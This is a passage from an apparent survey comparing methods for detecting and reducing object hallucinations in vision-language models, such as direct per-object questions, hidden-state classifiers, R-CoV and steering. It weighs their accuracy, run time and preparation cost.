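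The Princeton study covers only detection, so it doesn't show whether steering reduces hallucinations. It also leaves out methods that need further requests to the model, such as repeated sampling. Asking the model about each object seems to work better than any single detector in the study. In Wang and Lai's tests on COCO captions, the model's probability of answering "yes" reached an AUROC of 0.90 with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 with Qwen3-VL-8B. The best single internal detectors in the study reached 0.84 and 0.79 with the same models. The images and some of the scoring rules differed, but the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B is large.

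Direct questions are less reliable near the end of a caption, where hallucinations are most common. With a single threshold that rejected 35% of all objects, Wang and Lai's test wrongly rejected 5% to 18% of the real objects in the first fifth of the caption and 30% to 50% of those in the last fifth, depending on the model and dataset. Small or half-hidden objects probably account for some of the increase.

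Internal access makes it possible to warn of hallucination before the model has written anything, which re-querying can't do. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of eight open VLMs just before they began to answer. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the models, but only 0.61 for FastVLM-7B, or 0.70 with hidden states from the end of the image tokens.

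These scores may overstate how well the classifiers judge a particular picture. The 10,000 questions came from six benchmarks and included deliberately misleading questions and mathematical problems, so the classifiers could have learned which types of question a model tends to get wrong. With only the image features, their average AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.69. A user with labelled examples to train on could still save computation by using the classifiers to send risky questions to a better model straight away.

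### Requests, delay and preparation

Xie and colleagues report that R-CoV needed about 13 seconds per question to beat the unaided LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with at least 19 seconds for LogicCheckGPT. They measured this on one graphics card with POPE questions, each about a single object. A caption with ten objects would take much longer if the program checked them one after another.

Once R-CoV has an object's coordinates, it can generate the seven descriptions in parallel, and it can also check different objects in parallel. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of model calls, and the model must still locate a region before describing it. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* reports that methods that detect and then correct errors usually need either three to five model calls in sequence or external models.

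The table below shows how long several methods take to run and what a user has to prepare for each. The times come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences in time mean much.

| Method | Extra work | Measured time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, then rewriting during generation | One question per object | 1.07 to 1.14 times the normal time | Unlabelled images to set the threshold |
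| R-CoV | Eight VLM requests per object, plus text processing | About 13 seconds per POPE question to beat the unaided model | Choice of threshold |
| SSAV | Four detector calls per object | 1.16 times | Choice of detector and threshold |
| VCD | A second computation for every token | 2.0 times | Choice of noise and strength |
| Causal route gating | A gradient calculation for every token | 2.27 times | Choice of layers for each model |
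| CIPHER | One projection in each steered layer | About the normal time | 25,000 altered images, processed again for each model |

The method in the first row is fast partly because Wang and Lai ran the model themselves. Their program processes the image once and reuses the result for every question. An outside user has to send the image with each request, and may have to pay for it each time.

Steering seems to take the least time per answer, but Wang and Lai object that such figures leave out preparation. CAS uses a steering direction fitted to 161 artificial examples that people had checked by hand, and PAI needs settings chosen for each model on a labelled benchmark. Wang and Lai's full method also needs preparation. It requires 100 to 200 unlabelled images, and they used 1,160 labelled ones to choose which layers to read.

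The preparation matters less as the number of pictures grows. Asking about every object in 50 photographs, with ten objects in each, would take 500 short requests, while R-CoV would need 4,000. For a million photographs, the simple questions would take 10 million requests and R-CoV 80 million, so a few days spent preparing a steering method for an open model could save many times that much work. The user would have to repeat the preparation after switching models, whereas the question "Is there a chair in this image?" works with all of them.
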